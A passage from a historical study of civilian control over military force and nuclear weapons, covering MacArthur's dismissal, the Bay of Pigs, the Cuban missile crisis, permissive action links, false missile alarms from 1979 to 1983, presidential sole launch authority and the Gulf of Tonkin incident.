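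UN troops still had time to stop their advance when they took their first Chinese prisoners on about 25 October, a month before the main Chinese offensive. General Charles Willoughby, MacArthur's intelligence chief, reported organized Chinese units in Korea, but added on the 28th that the "auspicious time for intervention" had long since passed, according to Korean War Online's *Korean Service*. Two days later he flew to Korea, questioned 16 prisoners and called them stragglers. Interceptors also picked up a Chinese order for 30,000 maps of Korea, which Army intelligence estimated was enough for 30 divisions.

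The Joint Chiefs had told MacArthur to keep advancing as long as there was no threat of major Chinese or Soviet intervention. This civilian limit rested on a National Security Council decision, but in practice it was largely MacArthur who judged the threat and so decided whether the army stopped. On 28 November he reported that he faced 200,000 Chinese troops and a new war. Within a month the Chinese had driven his forces back below the 38th parallel.

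### Truman dismisses MacArthur

MacArthur wanted to bomb the Chinese bases across the Yalu, and Truman refused because he feared a wider war. On 1 December MacArthur told a magazine that this restriction was "an enormous handicap". Five days later Truman ordered officials and commanders to get clearance before making public statements on foreign and military policy. He sent the order to every major command and a long list of civilian agencies so that it would not seem aimed at MacArthur alone.

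By late March 1951 General Matthew Ridgway, who now led the army in Korea, had fought his way back to roughly the old border, and Truman prepared an offer to settle the war there. Before he could make it, MacArthur issued a statement on 24 March threatening to carry the war to China's coast and interior. Truman dropped the offer and sent MacArthur a reminder of the December order. According to Time's *The Little Man Who Dared*, a British correspondent that week reported a conversation in which MacArthur said that the politician had encroached on the soldier's realm, rather than the reverse.

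On 5 April Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, read out a letter in which MacArthur endorsed using Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan against the mainland. Truman dismissed MacArthur on 11 April because, he said, the general was "unable to give his whole-hearted support" to American and UN policy, as UPI reported that day.

Truman later wrote that the March statement had made him decide to dismiss MacArthur. Pearlman doubts this, because Truman's diary doesn't mention such a decision until 6 April. He thinks Truman had put up with MacArthur for months out of respect for great generals and fear of being remembered as a politician who lost a war by interfering. The letter to Martin made MacArthur look like a partisan opponent, whom Truman could dismiss with a clearer conscience.

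Truman may have had a further reason for dismissing MacArthur. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, recalled that the United States had broken Spanish and Portuguese codes and was reading diplomats' reports from Tokyo of their talks with MacArthur. Published accounts that draw on Nitze and a colleague date the important messages to mid-March. In them, diplomats supposedly reported MacArthur's prediction that he would expand the Korean War and settle the question of communist China for good. Truman reportedly considered this treachery, but he could not cite the messages without revealing that the United States could read them.

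If this is right, Truman had evidence about MacArthur that MacArthur did not control, which he lacked about the Chinese. It would also help explain why he seemed to act on a letter that was milder than the March statement. But the story depends mostly on what two officials remembered decades later, and Pearlman does not mention it. It is better treated as a plausible extra motive than as the hidden cause.

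The dismissal was unpopular, and two Senate committees held hearings in May and June. MacArthur told them that the Joint Chiefs shared his views. He had some grounds for this, because in January, when the UN seemed at risk of losing Korea, the chiefs had drawn up a list of possible measures against China. The chiefs replied that the list was tentative and that the army had since recovered. Bradley said that MacArthur's strategy would involve the country in "the wrong war, at the wrong place, at the wrong time", and against the wrong enemy. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, testified that Korea already occupied 80 to 85% of the Air Force's tactical strength. Bradley counted 35 Soviet divisions in the Far East that might join the war if it spread.

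Censors removed some of this evidence from the public transcript because it described how weak American forces were. The censored passages may better explain why the chiefs opposed MacArthur's strategy than why Truman dismissed him that particular week, although Smithsonian magazine's *The Redacted Testimony That Fully Explains Why General MacArthur Was Fired* makes the broader claim in its title.

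The Joint Chiefs found little evidence that MacArthur had ever disobeyed one of their direct orders, and they insisted that they had concurred in his dismissal but had not recommended it. This limited support was enough for Truman, because senators could no longer present the quarrel as one between soldiers and politicians. He did not need the chiefs' consent, but he relied on other generals to defend the decision in public, and his summer would have been much more difficult if they had sided with MacArthur.

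### Huntington's division of labour

Samuel Huntington, whose theory Cohen later opposed with his "unequal dialogue", began *The Soldier and the State* (1957) with the problem that armed forces strong enough to defend a country could also take it over. One solution is to give civilians as much power over officers as possible, but presidents, legislators and parties compete, and each will try to use the army against the others.

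Huntington proposed treating officers as professionals, much like doctors. They advise the politicians, who decide whether to fight and how much to sacrifice, and then run the operations themselves. In return for control over operations, they stay out of politics and obey policies they dislike. He called this "objective control" and thought it made armies both more obedient and better at fighting.

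A minister who directs battalions will usually do it badly, and officers who see politicians doing military work will start doing political work themselves. But Huntington did not give generals a veto over policy. He thought that German generals who expected Hitler's foreign policy to ruin the country still had a duty to carry it out, but that Hitler intruded on their profession when he later dictated the movements of battalions.

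Huntington's theory is stronger than the phrase "leave it to the generals" suggests. In it, officers obey because their profession requires it, unlike the officers in Feaver's model, so a president with poor information can still trust them. The theory would be very useful if armies reliably produced such officers.

The theory explains MacArthur's dismissal well, since a general who campaigns against his government's policy has broken the bargain. It also explains Truman's mistake at Wake Island, where he asked MacArthur a political question, what the Chinese government would decide, and treated the answer as military expertise. The theory is less helpful about the advance to the Yalu. Commanders normally decide where a division halts, but in North Korea an advance of a few dozen miles might bring China into the war, so the decision was both military and political.

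Applied to Cuba, Huntington's argument implies that a president should decide what he wants, approve or reject the plan, and let professionals carry it out. It also implies that the chiefs would be cautious, because Huntington believed that professional officers want large forces but rarely want war.

### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. The agency had first chosen a beach near the town of Trinidad, close to hills where the exiles could hide if the landing failed. President John F. Kennedy wanted a less conspicuous landing, so the planners moved it to a swampy bay farther west. Kennedy also reduced the first air strike on Castro's airfields and cancelled the second. Castro's forces defeated the exiles in three days, killing more than a hundred and capturing nearly 1,200.

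A Huntingtonian can cite the Bay of Pigs as strong evidence against civilian interference in military operations. Kennedy changed the plan for political reasons until it was neither secret nor strong. A second air strike might have saved the supply ships, but the 1,400 invaders faced an army and militia many times as large. Without a general uprising, more bombing would probably have only delayed their defeat.

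The larger failure was in how Kennedy learned about the plan. Each group involved could assume that someone else had checked it. The CIA officers who had designed the operation were also his main source on whether it would work, and they kept the plan from most of the agency's analysts. The Joint Chiefs gave the Trinidad version a "fair" chance of success, and the officer who chose that word later explained that he had meant about three in ten. The Chiefs also preferred Trinidad to the new site but did not press the point with Kennedy.

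Kennedy told his adviser Theodore Sorensen, "All my life I've known better than to depend on the experts." He told the journalist Benjamin Bradlee that he would advise his successor to watch the generals and not to assume that their opinions on military matters were worth much just because they were military men. This judgment was harsh on the chiefs, because the plan they had reviewed was another agency's.

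Kennedy's staff set up the White House Situation Room in the spring of 1961 so that cables from the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA came to them directly. He appointed General Maxwell Taylor, who had retired from the Army, as his military adviser, and in 1962 made him chairman of the Joint Chiefs. In June 1961 he told the chiefs that he expected them to consider more than purely military factors, nearly the opposite of what Huntington recommended.

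### The missile crisis

In September 1962 the CIA repeated much of its mistake of 1950. Its analysts estimated that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because the move would be too risky and unlike anything the Soviets had done before. John McCone, the agency's director, disagreed. Meanwhile, Kennedy's civilian advisers feared losing a U-2 spy plane, so they restricted flights over the island, which limited the evidence he could get for about five weeks.

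The flights resumed over western Cuba on 14 October. An Air Force pilot flew the aircraft, but the film went to the National Photographic Interpretation Center in Washington. The CIA ran it, partly with staff from the military services, and it was not part of any command that would carry out an attack. On 15 October its analysts recognized medium-range ballistic missiles, partly by comparing the photographs with technical manuals that a Soviet officer, Oleg Penkovsky, had passed to the West. Kennedy saw the pictures the next morning.

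The photographs showed Kennedy the missile sites in Cuba, and his first inclination was to bomb them. But the Soviets did not know he had found the sites, so he could spend six days arguing with a small group of advisers about what to do before he had to say anything in public.

On 19 October the chiefs urged Kennedy to launch a large air strike without warning, and most of them wanted an invasion to follow. They had serious reasons to prefer this to a blockade, which could not remove missiles already in Cuba and would give the crews time to hide them or make them ready to fire. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, thought a blockade would lead to war anyway and called it "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". Kennedy answered that the Soviets would have to respond to an attack, probably by taking West Berlin, leaving him almost no option but nuclear weapons.

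Two days later Taylor told Kennedy that the Air Force could destroy at most 90% of the missiles it had located. One surviving missile could destroy an American city, so this was a strong argument against the strike, though Taylor represented the chiefs who were recommending it. Kennedy had asked a precise question, and in this case Taylor's honest answer was as useful to him as a separate source.

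Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" on 22 October, and it took effect on the 24th. He chose the word because a blockade is an act of war. The Navy would stop ships carrying weapons to Cuba, and Kennedy wanted to choose which ships and when. Nobody fired on a merchant ship during the quarantine. Kennedy let a tanker through on the 25th, and on the 26th sailors boarded a Lebanese freighter that the Soviets had chartered and were unlikely to fight over.

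Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued about these procedures with Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, in its command centre at the Pentagon. In McNamara's version, he asked what the Navy would do when a Soviet ship reached the line, and Anderson said it would hail the ship. McNamara asked in what language, and what would happen if the ship did not stop. When Anderson described a shot across the bow and then one into the rudder, McNamara told him not to fire at anything without permission. According to the journalist Elie Abel's 1966 book on the crisis, Anderson waved the Navy's regulations and told McNamara to go back to his office.

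Anderson denied brandishing any manual and remembered a calmer conversation. He said he had suggested in good humour that they both return to their offices, and that McNamara took it badly. Anderson may have seemed evasive when McNamara asked about a ship that was out of position. The ship was following a Soviet submarine, and he did not want to discuss that in front of people without the right clearance.

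The two versions differ more over tone than over the issue. Anderson thought the Navy knew how to run a blockade once the president had ordered one, which is almost exactly Huntington's division of labour. McNamara thought each interception was a message to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, so the choice of which shot to fire was part of the policy. McNamara had the better argument about the ships, but this did not mean he understood everything else the Navy was doing or what it might provoke.

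### What Kennedy could not see

Kennedy did not know that the Soviet forces in Cuba had about a hundred tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use against an invasion fleet or troops on the beaches. American analysts had spotted a launcher that could fire nuclear rockets but had not found the warheads. They also thought the island had around 10,000 Soviet troops, when it had about 42,000. Military planners, assuming that nobody would use nuclear weapons, expected about 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days of an invasion.

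McNamara learned of the tactical nuclear weapons only in 1992, from the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov at a conference in Havana. Participants and historians have since disputed whether the Soviet commander in Cuba ever had permission to use them on his own. By 27 October 1962 Moscow had told him not to, but as far as is known, the weapons had no coded locks to stop him. The case against invading was therefore much stronger than Kennedy realized when he rejected an invasion.

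Civilians themselves approved the riskiest part of the quarantine. On 24 October McNamara explained to Kennedy that the Navy would drop small practice depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface. The State Department sent the procedure to Moscow, but submarine officers later said it never reached them. The Americans did not know that four of the submarines each carried a nuclear torpedo.

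On 27 October American ships surrounded B-59, one of the four Soviet submarines, and dropped their signalling charges. The crew were exhausted, the air was foul and they had been out of touch with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. According to Orlov, Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped to calm Savitsky. Other Soviet submariners doubt that Savitsky came so close to firing. On either account, the crew could have mistaken the American warning for an attack.

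The same day, an American U-2 pilot, Charles Maultsby, lost his way on a flight to the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and he strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect him. Because of the alert, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. Kennedy had not ordered the flight, and nobody had thought to cancel it. Khrushchev complained the next day that his forces might have taken the plane for a bomber.

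Khrushchev had similar trouble with his own commanders. Also on the 27th, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot without asking Moscow. Kennedy and his advisers had earlier agreed to bomb a missile site if this happened, and the chiefs were now pressing for a full air strike within two days. Kennedy ordered neither attack. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its own missiles from Turkey if the arrangement stayed secret. On the 28th Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba.

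The photographs mattered mainly because they came early. If Kennedy had learned of the missiles from a Soviet announcement, he would have had to respond within hours, and on the first day he favoured an air strike. The photographs gave him six days to find out what a strike could not do and to change his mind. This is the best evidence from the period that independent information helps civilians overrule commanders, although Truman had a month after the first Chinese prisoners were taken in Korea and made little use of it.

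On 27 October, Kennedy did not know about the torpedo or the stray flight while they were most dangerous, and he could not contact the Soviet officers who had to interpret them. Acheson, who had advised him to bomb the missiles, later attributed Kennedy's success to "plain dumb luck", which is a fair description of that Saturday. But the air strike Acheson wanted would have killed Soviet soldiers on the first day and probably led to an invasion of an island with a hundred undetected nuclear weapons, so it would have needed much more luck than the quarantine did.

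## Nuclear custody, coded locks and false alarms, 1946–1983

In August 1945, days after American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Truman learned that commanders planned to drop a third atomic bomb on the 19th. He told them not to use another without his explicit approval, as Kos and Gibbons recount in *A Sobering Duty* (2025). The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then put a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of the bombs. The armed forces could have them only if the president told the commission to hand them over.

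Civilian custody was a strong physical control because the nuclear material in early bombs sat in a separate capsule that a crew inserted shortly before use. The Air Force could store the casings and practise with them while the commission kept the capsules. The Soviet Union began in a similar way. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) writes that the industry that built the first Soviet weapons also stored and assembled them, and released them to the troops only when necessary.

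In July 1948 American defence officials asked Truman to give the military custody of the atomic bombs, which the Atomic Energy Commission held. They argued that the commission might be too slow in a surprise attack and that the forces needed to be familiar with the weapons they would use. Truman refused. Defense Secretary James Forrestal wrote in his diary that the president did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. But in April 1951, days before he dismissed MacArthur, Truman transferred nine complete bombs to the Air Force.

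The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes in detail how Dwight Eisenhower transferred most of the others during the 1950s. By the end of the decade, new weapons had their nuclear material sealed inside, so civilians could no longer hold back a capsule. Lyndon Johnson gave the armed forces the remaining finished weapons in 1967. Civilians had been able to prevent a nuclear attack by not releasing the commission's capsules, but now they depended on officers to wait for an order.

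### Orders given in advance

A Soviet attack on Washington might kill everyone who could give that order. Eisenhower therefore authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, a practice called predelegation. He began in the mid-1950s with instructions for the air defence of the United States, according to Burr's (2001) edited collection of declassified documents. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reported that he approved wider instructions for top commanders in late 1959.

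The 1959 instructions were mainly for an attack after which "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and defence officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. According to a summary in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, an earlier draft allowed commanders to use only as many weapons as they needed, and only against military targets. It also required them to report to the president immediately.

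Predelegation is still a civilian decision, but the civilian makes it before knowing the circumstances. Its weakness is that the commander must judge those circumstances himself, as MacArthur largely did in Korea in 1950 when assessing whether China was about to intervene. A general who could not reach the White House would have to decide whether the Soviets had destroyed it or a telephone line had failed. Kennedy and Johnson seem to have kept Eisenhower's instructions.

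### The inspection of 1960

By 1960 the United States had also placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. Americans were supposed to keep custody until war came, when allied crews would fire the missiles or fly the bombers. In November and December that year, a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy went to see how this worked. It visited more than fifteen installations in eight countries, from the United Kingdom to Turkey, according to a letter in the National Security Archive's collection.

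Scientists from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories accompanied the subcommittee. One of them, Harold Agnew, later recalled German aircraft on a runway, loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single young American soldier with a rifle. Although the bombs were officially in American custody, the soldier could hardly have stopped the pilots if they had decided to take off.

In 1960 the committee had asked Agnew and John Foster of Livermore to study an electronic lock, and its report urged the president to adopt one. The legislators had independent information because they had seen the runways themselves and brought experts who could propose a remedy.

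Kennedy read the report early in 1961 and stopped sending more weapons to allied forces. By the spring of 1962 he had decided to resume, as officials told the committee at a meeting recorded in *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962). On 6 June he ordered the locks in a White House memorandum, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which covered every nuclear weapon in the NATO commands, including those that American forces held. The locks would therefore restrain his own officers as well as foreign pilots. Most of the locks did not yet exist when the missile crisis began four months later.

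### What the lock does

A permissive action link interrupts the electrical path that arms a weapon until someone enters the right code. The first locks took four digits, which allows 10,000 codes. Later ones took six or more and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. A thief with ten guesses at a six-digit code would have a one in 100,000 chance of success.

The lock restored some of the protection that the separate capsule had provided, since a crew could again have a weapon without being able to use it. It was also much faster, because a headquarters could radio a code in seconds. But the lock opens with the right code whatever the sender's reasons, and it cannot recall a missile. It also does little to prevent an explosion if a bomber crashes and burns, so engineers use other devices for that.

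The armed services worried mainly that the code might not arrive in wartime. An enemy could make the weapons unusable without attacking them by destroying the headquarters that held the codes, and the lock added parts that could break. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that the weapons in Europe were safe enough for their purpose and that no single device could be expected to improve both safety and readiness. The laboratory that developed the lock had first called it a "prescribed action link" and chose "permissive" partly because it would sound less restrictive to officers. The Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War because a submerged boat might not receive the code.

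According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official, thought in July 1961 that an electronic lock was years away from development, though he also thought an accidental detonation had a "finite probability".

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must work whenever the president orders its use and never otherwise. These requirements conflict. Suppose a weapon arms only if a switch closes, and the switch fails to close on command once in 100 times and closes by mistake once in 1,000 times. Adding a second, independent switch that must also close reduces the chance of accidental arming to one in a million, but raises the chance that the weapon will fail on command from 1% to about 2%.

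An engineer could instead wire the switches side by side, so that either one is enough. The weapon would fail to arm on command only once in 10,000 times, but it would arm by mistake about once in 500. Better switches would improve all of these figures, so the chiefs were wrong if they meant that safety always reduces readiness. But with any given pair of switches, the engineer has to choose between the two. Presidents faced the same choice when setting procedures. Predelegation made it more likely that the forces could retaliate after losing their leaders, but also that a commander would use nuclear weapons without a president's order.

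The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated American bombers and land-based missiles, may have found a way to install locks without reducing its readiness. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for its Minuteman missiles until it had a feasibility report, according to *Permissive link for Minuteman* from The President and the Bomb. The missiles later received a coded control, but Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, said that the code was eight zeros until 1977 and that every crew knew it. Blair (2015) explained that crews had to set a panel in their underground control centre to 00000000 before their launch keys would work.

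After the press picked up the claim in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported the Air Force's answer that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile). Blair had worked with the locking panel, which makes his account hard to dismiss, but he had first-hand knowledge only of the years he served. If he was right, officials could have truthfully told Congress that the missiles had locks even though every launch crew knew the code.

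### The screens of November 1979

Locks could not stop a president from ordering a launch because of a false warning. By the late 1970s the United States used satellites to detect the heat of rocket engines and radars to detect the missiles themselves. The sensors sent their data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which passed its analysis to Strategic Air Command, to the Pentagon's command centre and to a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and some of the radars also had direct lines to all four posts. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, called the combination of satellite and radar data an important cross-check. A land-based Soviet missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine much less.

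On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. A simulated attack, intended for testing the computers, had got into the live display, and the system automatically sent it to the other posts. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Jimmy Carter, explains how officers caught the mistake. The satellites and radars were working normally but had detected nothing. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within a minute, and officers on a telephone conference judged the warning false in less than six. The alert had already prompted ten fighters to take off, along with the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

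The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a more alarming account by Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA. Colonel William Odom called Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, so he waited for confirmation. Odom called back and said there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

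Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and it fits the official six minutes only if the calls came very close together. But Odom had similar trouble with another alarm, apparently the one on 3 October, when a radar in Oregon registered a falling piece of rocket as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes him wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

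### The chip of June 1980

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screens cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's screens showed 200 missiles and, soon after, 220 that had supposedly already landed.

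NORAD's own screens showed no attack. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip was replacing some zeros with twos. The error arose after NORAD had analysed the data, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending.

Hart and Goldwater found that officers rejected the warning within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The mismatch between posts was partly luck. If the chip had sent every post the same believable figure, comparing screens would have seemed to confirm an attack, although the direct lines from the sensors would still have contradicted it.

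Officers disbelieved the warning much sooner than they ended the alert. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconstructs the night from declassified records, reports that NORAD gave the all clear at 2:28 and judged the information false at 2:40. At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless raised the alert to a conference of senior commanders, which automatically set off further precautions, and the Pacific forces' airborne command post took off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first warning. Hart and Goldwater thought the duty officer had convened it to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The paper calls this explanation too generous and blames checklists, which gave officers no step for saying that they did not trust the machine.

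On 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, the false missiles reappeared and SAC's crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes. Afterwards, NORAD changed the test message and added a display of its outgoing data. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data under most conditions.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had prevented any irrevocable step and that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. This is fair, since starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse. Defense Secretary Harold Brown also defended the "human safeguards", but in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) he told Carter that he had less confidence in the computers and that repeated false alarms might cause officers to ignore a real attack warning. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147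 conferences on detected events that might have threatened North America, and none of those events was an attack.

The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same errors could have been far more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. On 15 March 1980, the Soviets fired four submarine missiles in training, and one seemed to threaten a wide area. If the chip had failed that day, the officers could not have relied on their best evidence of a false alarm, that the sensors showed no launch. A ban on letting AI decide on a launch, which members of Congress have proposed, would not address this problem, because the person deciding would still depend on what the screens showed.

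### Petrov's alarm in September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the Soviet satellite-warning centre south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile. Within a few minutes it reported several more and upgraded the warning to a missile attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But operators could also look at the satellite's picture, which did not confirm a launch.

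Petrov told his superiors the alarm was false. He thought the Americans would not attack without warning, and certainly not with a handful of missiles. He also knew the system was new and unreliable. According to press accounts based on his interviews, he decided about five minutes after the first alarm, and the missiles' flight would have taken around half an hour. An investigation later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult light.

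The picture came from the same satellites as the alarm, so it was only partly independent. It helped because the error was in the software that interpreted the signal. Soviet radars would have been a better check, but none were far enough forward to detect missiles early, and waiting for radar confirmation would have used up much of the remaining time.

Podvig thinks the many accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war exaggerate the danger, because Soviet procedure did not call for a launch on a warning alone. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would next have conferred with the political leaders, who could issue a "preliminary command" that connected the system for carrying launch orders but did not launch anything. The General Staff would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before the leaders gave a launch order.

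The Soviet Union could plan to wait because it expected enough missiles to survive. Under the assumptions in one document Podvig cites, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but they could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Soviet designers also wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a collision with a large asteroid. Much of the evidence comes from memoirs and interviews, and nobody can be sure that frightened leaders would have followed the procedure. But the procedure gave them more time than Carter would have had, and Petrov's judgment was probably one of several chances to stop a launch.

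### A president's order without a veto

If a president has accurate information but still gives a reckless order to launch nuclear weapons, nobody has the legal power to veto it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress to order a launch. Officers must transmit and carry out the order unless it is clearly illegal, and may not refuse it merely because they think it would be disastrous.

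The president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons began as a protection against the military. In 1948 the National Security Council reserved the decision to use atomic weapons for the president, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* describes sole authority as a way to keep rogue commanders from launching. Its legal basis is disputed. The Congressional Research Service calls the authority inherent in the president's role as commander in chief, while the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition. If it rests mostly on tradition, Congress has more room to change it.

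In August 1974, as Richard Nixon was about to resign, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military leaders to consult him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. No written instruction has been found, and accounts differ on whether he had in mind nuclear weapons or troops in Washington. Schlesinger was a civilian and normally came between the president and the commanders in the chain of command, so his request did not simply put generals above politicians, but he had no legal power to cancel a presidential order.

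In 2021 the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported that General Mark Milley, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had telephoned his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to say that the United States was not about to attack. They also reported that on 8 January, two days after a crowd supporting Donald Trump stormed the Capitol, Milley told officers in the Pentagon's command centre to involve him if an order to launch came. Milley replied that civilian officials knew of the calls and that he was only reminding the officers of the established procedure. In a September 2021 memorandum to Congress, which the Congressional Research Service describes, he placed himself in the chain of communication for a nuclear order but not in the chain of command.

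The objection to what Milley reportedly did is that a general who blocks a lawful order because he distrusts the president has taken a power that voters gave to someone else. Another general could use that precedent against a president who wanted to end a war. Milley's defenders can reply that asking for the normal consultation is not a veto, and that an officer has to confirm that an order is genuine. That reply holds if he would have passed the order on, but if he meant to stop it, he was overriding a civilian, even if his reasons were good.

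Reformers have proposed legal checks instead. *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* examines proposals for collective decisions, including one that would require Congress to approve the first use of nuclear weapons. A vote would be too slow if missiles were a few minutes away, but a president considering a first strike would usually have more time. Opponents worry that an enemy might doubt American threats that depended on a vote in Congress. Requiring the defence secretary's consent would be quicker and would keep the veto with a civilian, but the president could dismiss a secretary who refused.

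## False reports, rival advice and civilian deference from Vietnam to Afghanistan

On 4 August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, the Maddox and the Turner Joy, reported that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking them. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes in reply, and three days later Congress authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia. North Vietnamese boats had attacked the Maddox on 2 August, but nobody attacked either ship on the 4th. Johnson had full authority over the response and a working channel to the aircraft carriers, but he acted on false reports.

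### The second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin

The Maddox was collecting intelligence along North Vietnam's coast while South Vietnamese commandos raided nearby islands in a Pentagon-run programme. Hanyok was a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. His *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* reconstructs the night of the 4th from the agency's files.

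That evening, Marines at a listening post in South Vietnam intercepted part of an order telling North Vietnamese boats to prepare for "military operations". They took this to mean an attack on the destroyers and sent an urgent warning. The order was about salvaging two boats damaged on the 2nd. A Navy post in the Philippines read the same message as an instruction to refuel the boats, but gave its report a lower priority, so it went out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting.

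The crews, expecting an attack, saw objects appear and vanish on their radar. The Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds. Sonar operators reported over two dozen torpedoes, but they were mostly hearing the noise of the destroyers' own propellers, reflected off the rudders as the ships swerved. Pilots overhead saw the destroyers' wakes but no other boats. Within an hour after the firing ended, Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, reported that the action left "many doubts" and suggested searching for wreckage in the morning.

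By 2 p.m. in Washington, Johnson had approved air strikes. About half an hour later, the NSA issued a translation of a North Vietnamese message that seemed to describe the battle and the loss of two ships. Shortly before 5 p.m., Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed five reasons to believe the attack had happened. Two were sightings of lights, two were statements from that single message, and the fifth was the opinion of the Pacific commander, who was working largely from the same reports.

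The NSA had combined two messages into one. The Navy's post had translated the key phrase as the sacrifice of two "comrades", probably men killed on 2 August, and the NSA changed "comrades" to "ships". The North Vietnamese must also have written the message at about the time the destroyers opened fire, too early to report the result.

Hanyok argues that NSA staff left nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts out of their later summaries to support the Navy's account. The agency's policy director, Louis Giles, replied in the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that there had been no attack but denied that the NSA had skewed the evidence, and pointed out that Johnson had learned of the doubt over "comrades" and "ships". Giles was right about Johnson, who mentioned the doubt in his memoirs. But Giles also claimed that the NSA consistently treated the intercepts as inconclusive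 from 5 August, although the agency wrote in its 6 August summary that they showed "irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had fought the destroyers.

Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, also argued against Giles that when the Marines reported that the suspected boats were under tow, NSA analysts suggested without evidence that other boats had come from a different base. Those boats would have needed to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour, about 58% above their top speed, to arrive in time.

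Johnson could have waited for Herrick's search, since no further attack was under way. But he was running for president against Barry Goldwater, who would have called any delay weakness. The false report was harmful mainly because Johnson had already decided to act and was looking for confirmation.

### Choosing targets over lunch

From March 1965 Johnson bombed North Vietnam for more than three years. The Joint Chiefs proposed targets, and Johnson, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk approved, postponed or refused many of them, often over lunch on Tuesdays. General Earle Wheeler, the chiefs' chairman, did not attend the lunches regularly until late 1967.

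Johnson had a good reason for choosing bombing targets at his Tuesday lunches, though officers have complained about them ever since. In 1950 Truman had left MacArthur to judge how close he could go to China, and the Chinese had entered the Korean War. Johnson kept bombers away from the Chinese border and, for long periods, from the centres of Hanoi and Haiphong. China sent engineers and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam but never fought the Americans openly in the South.

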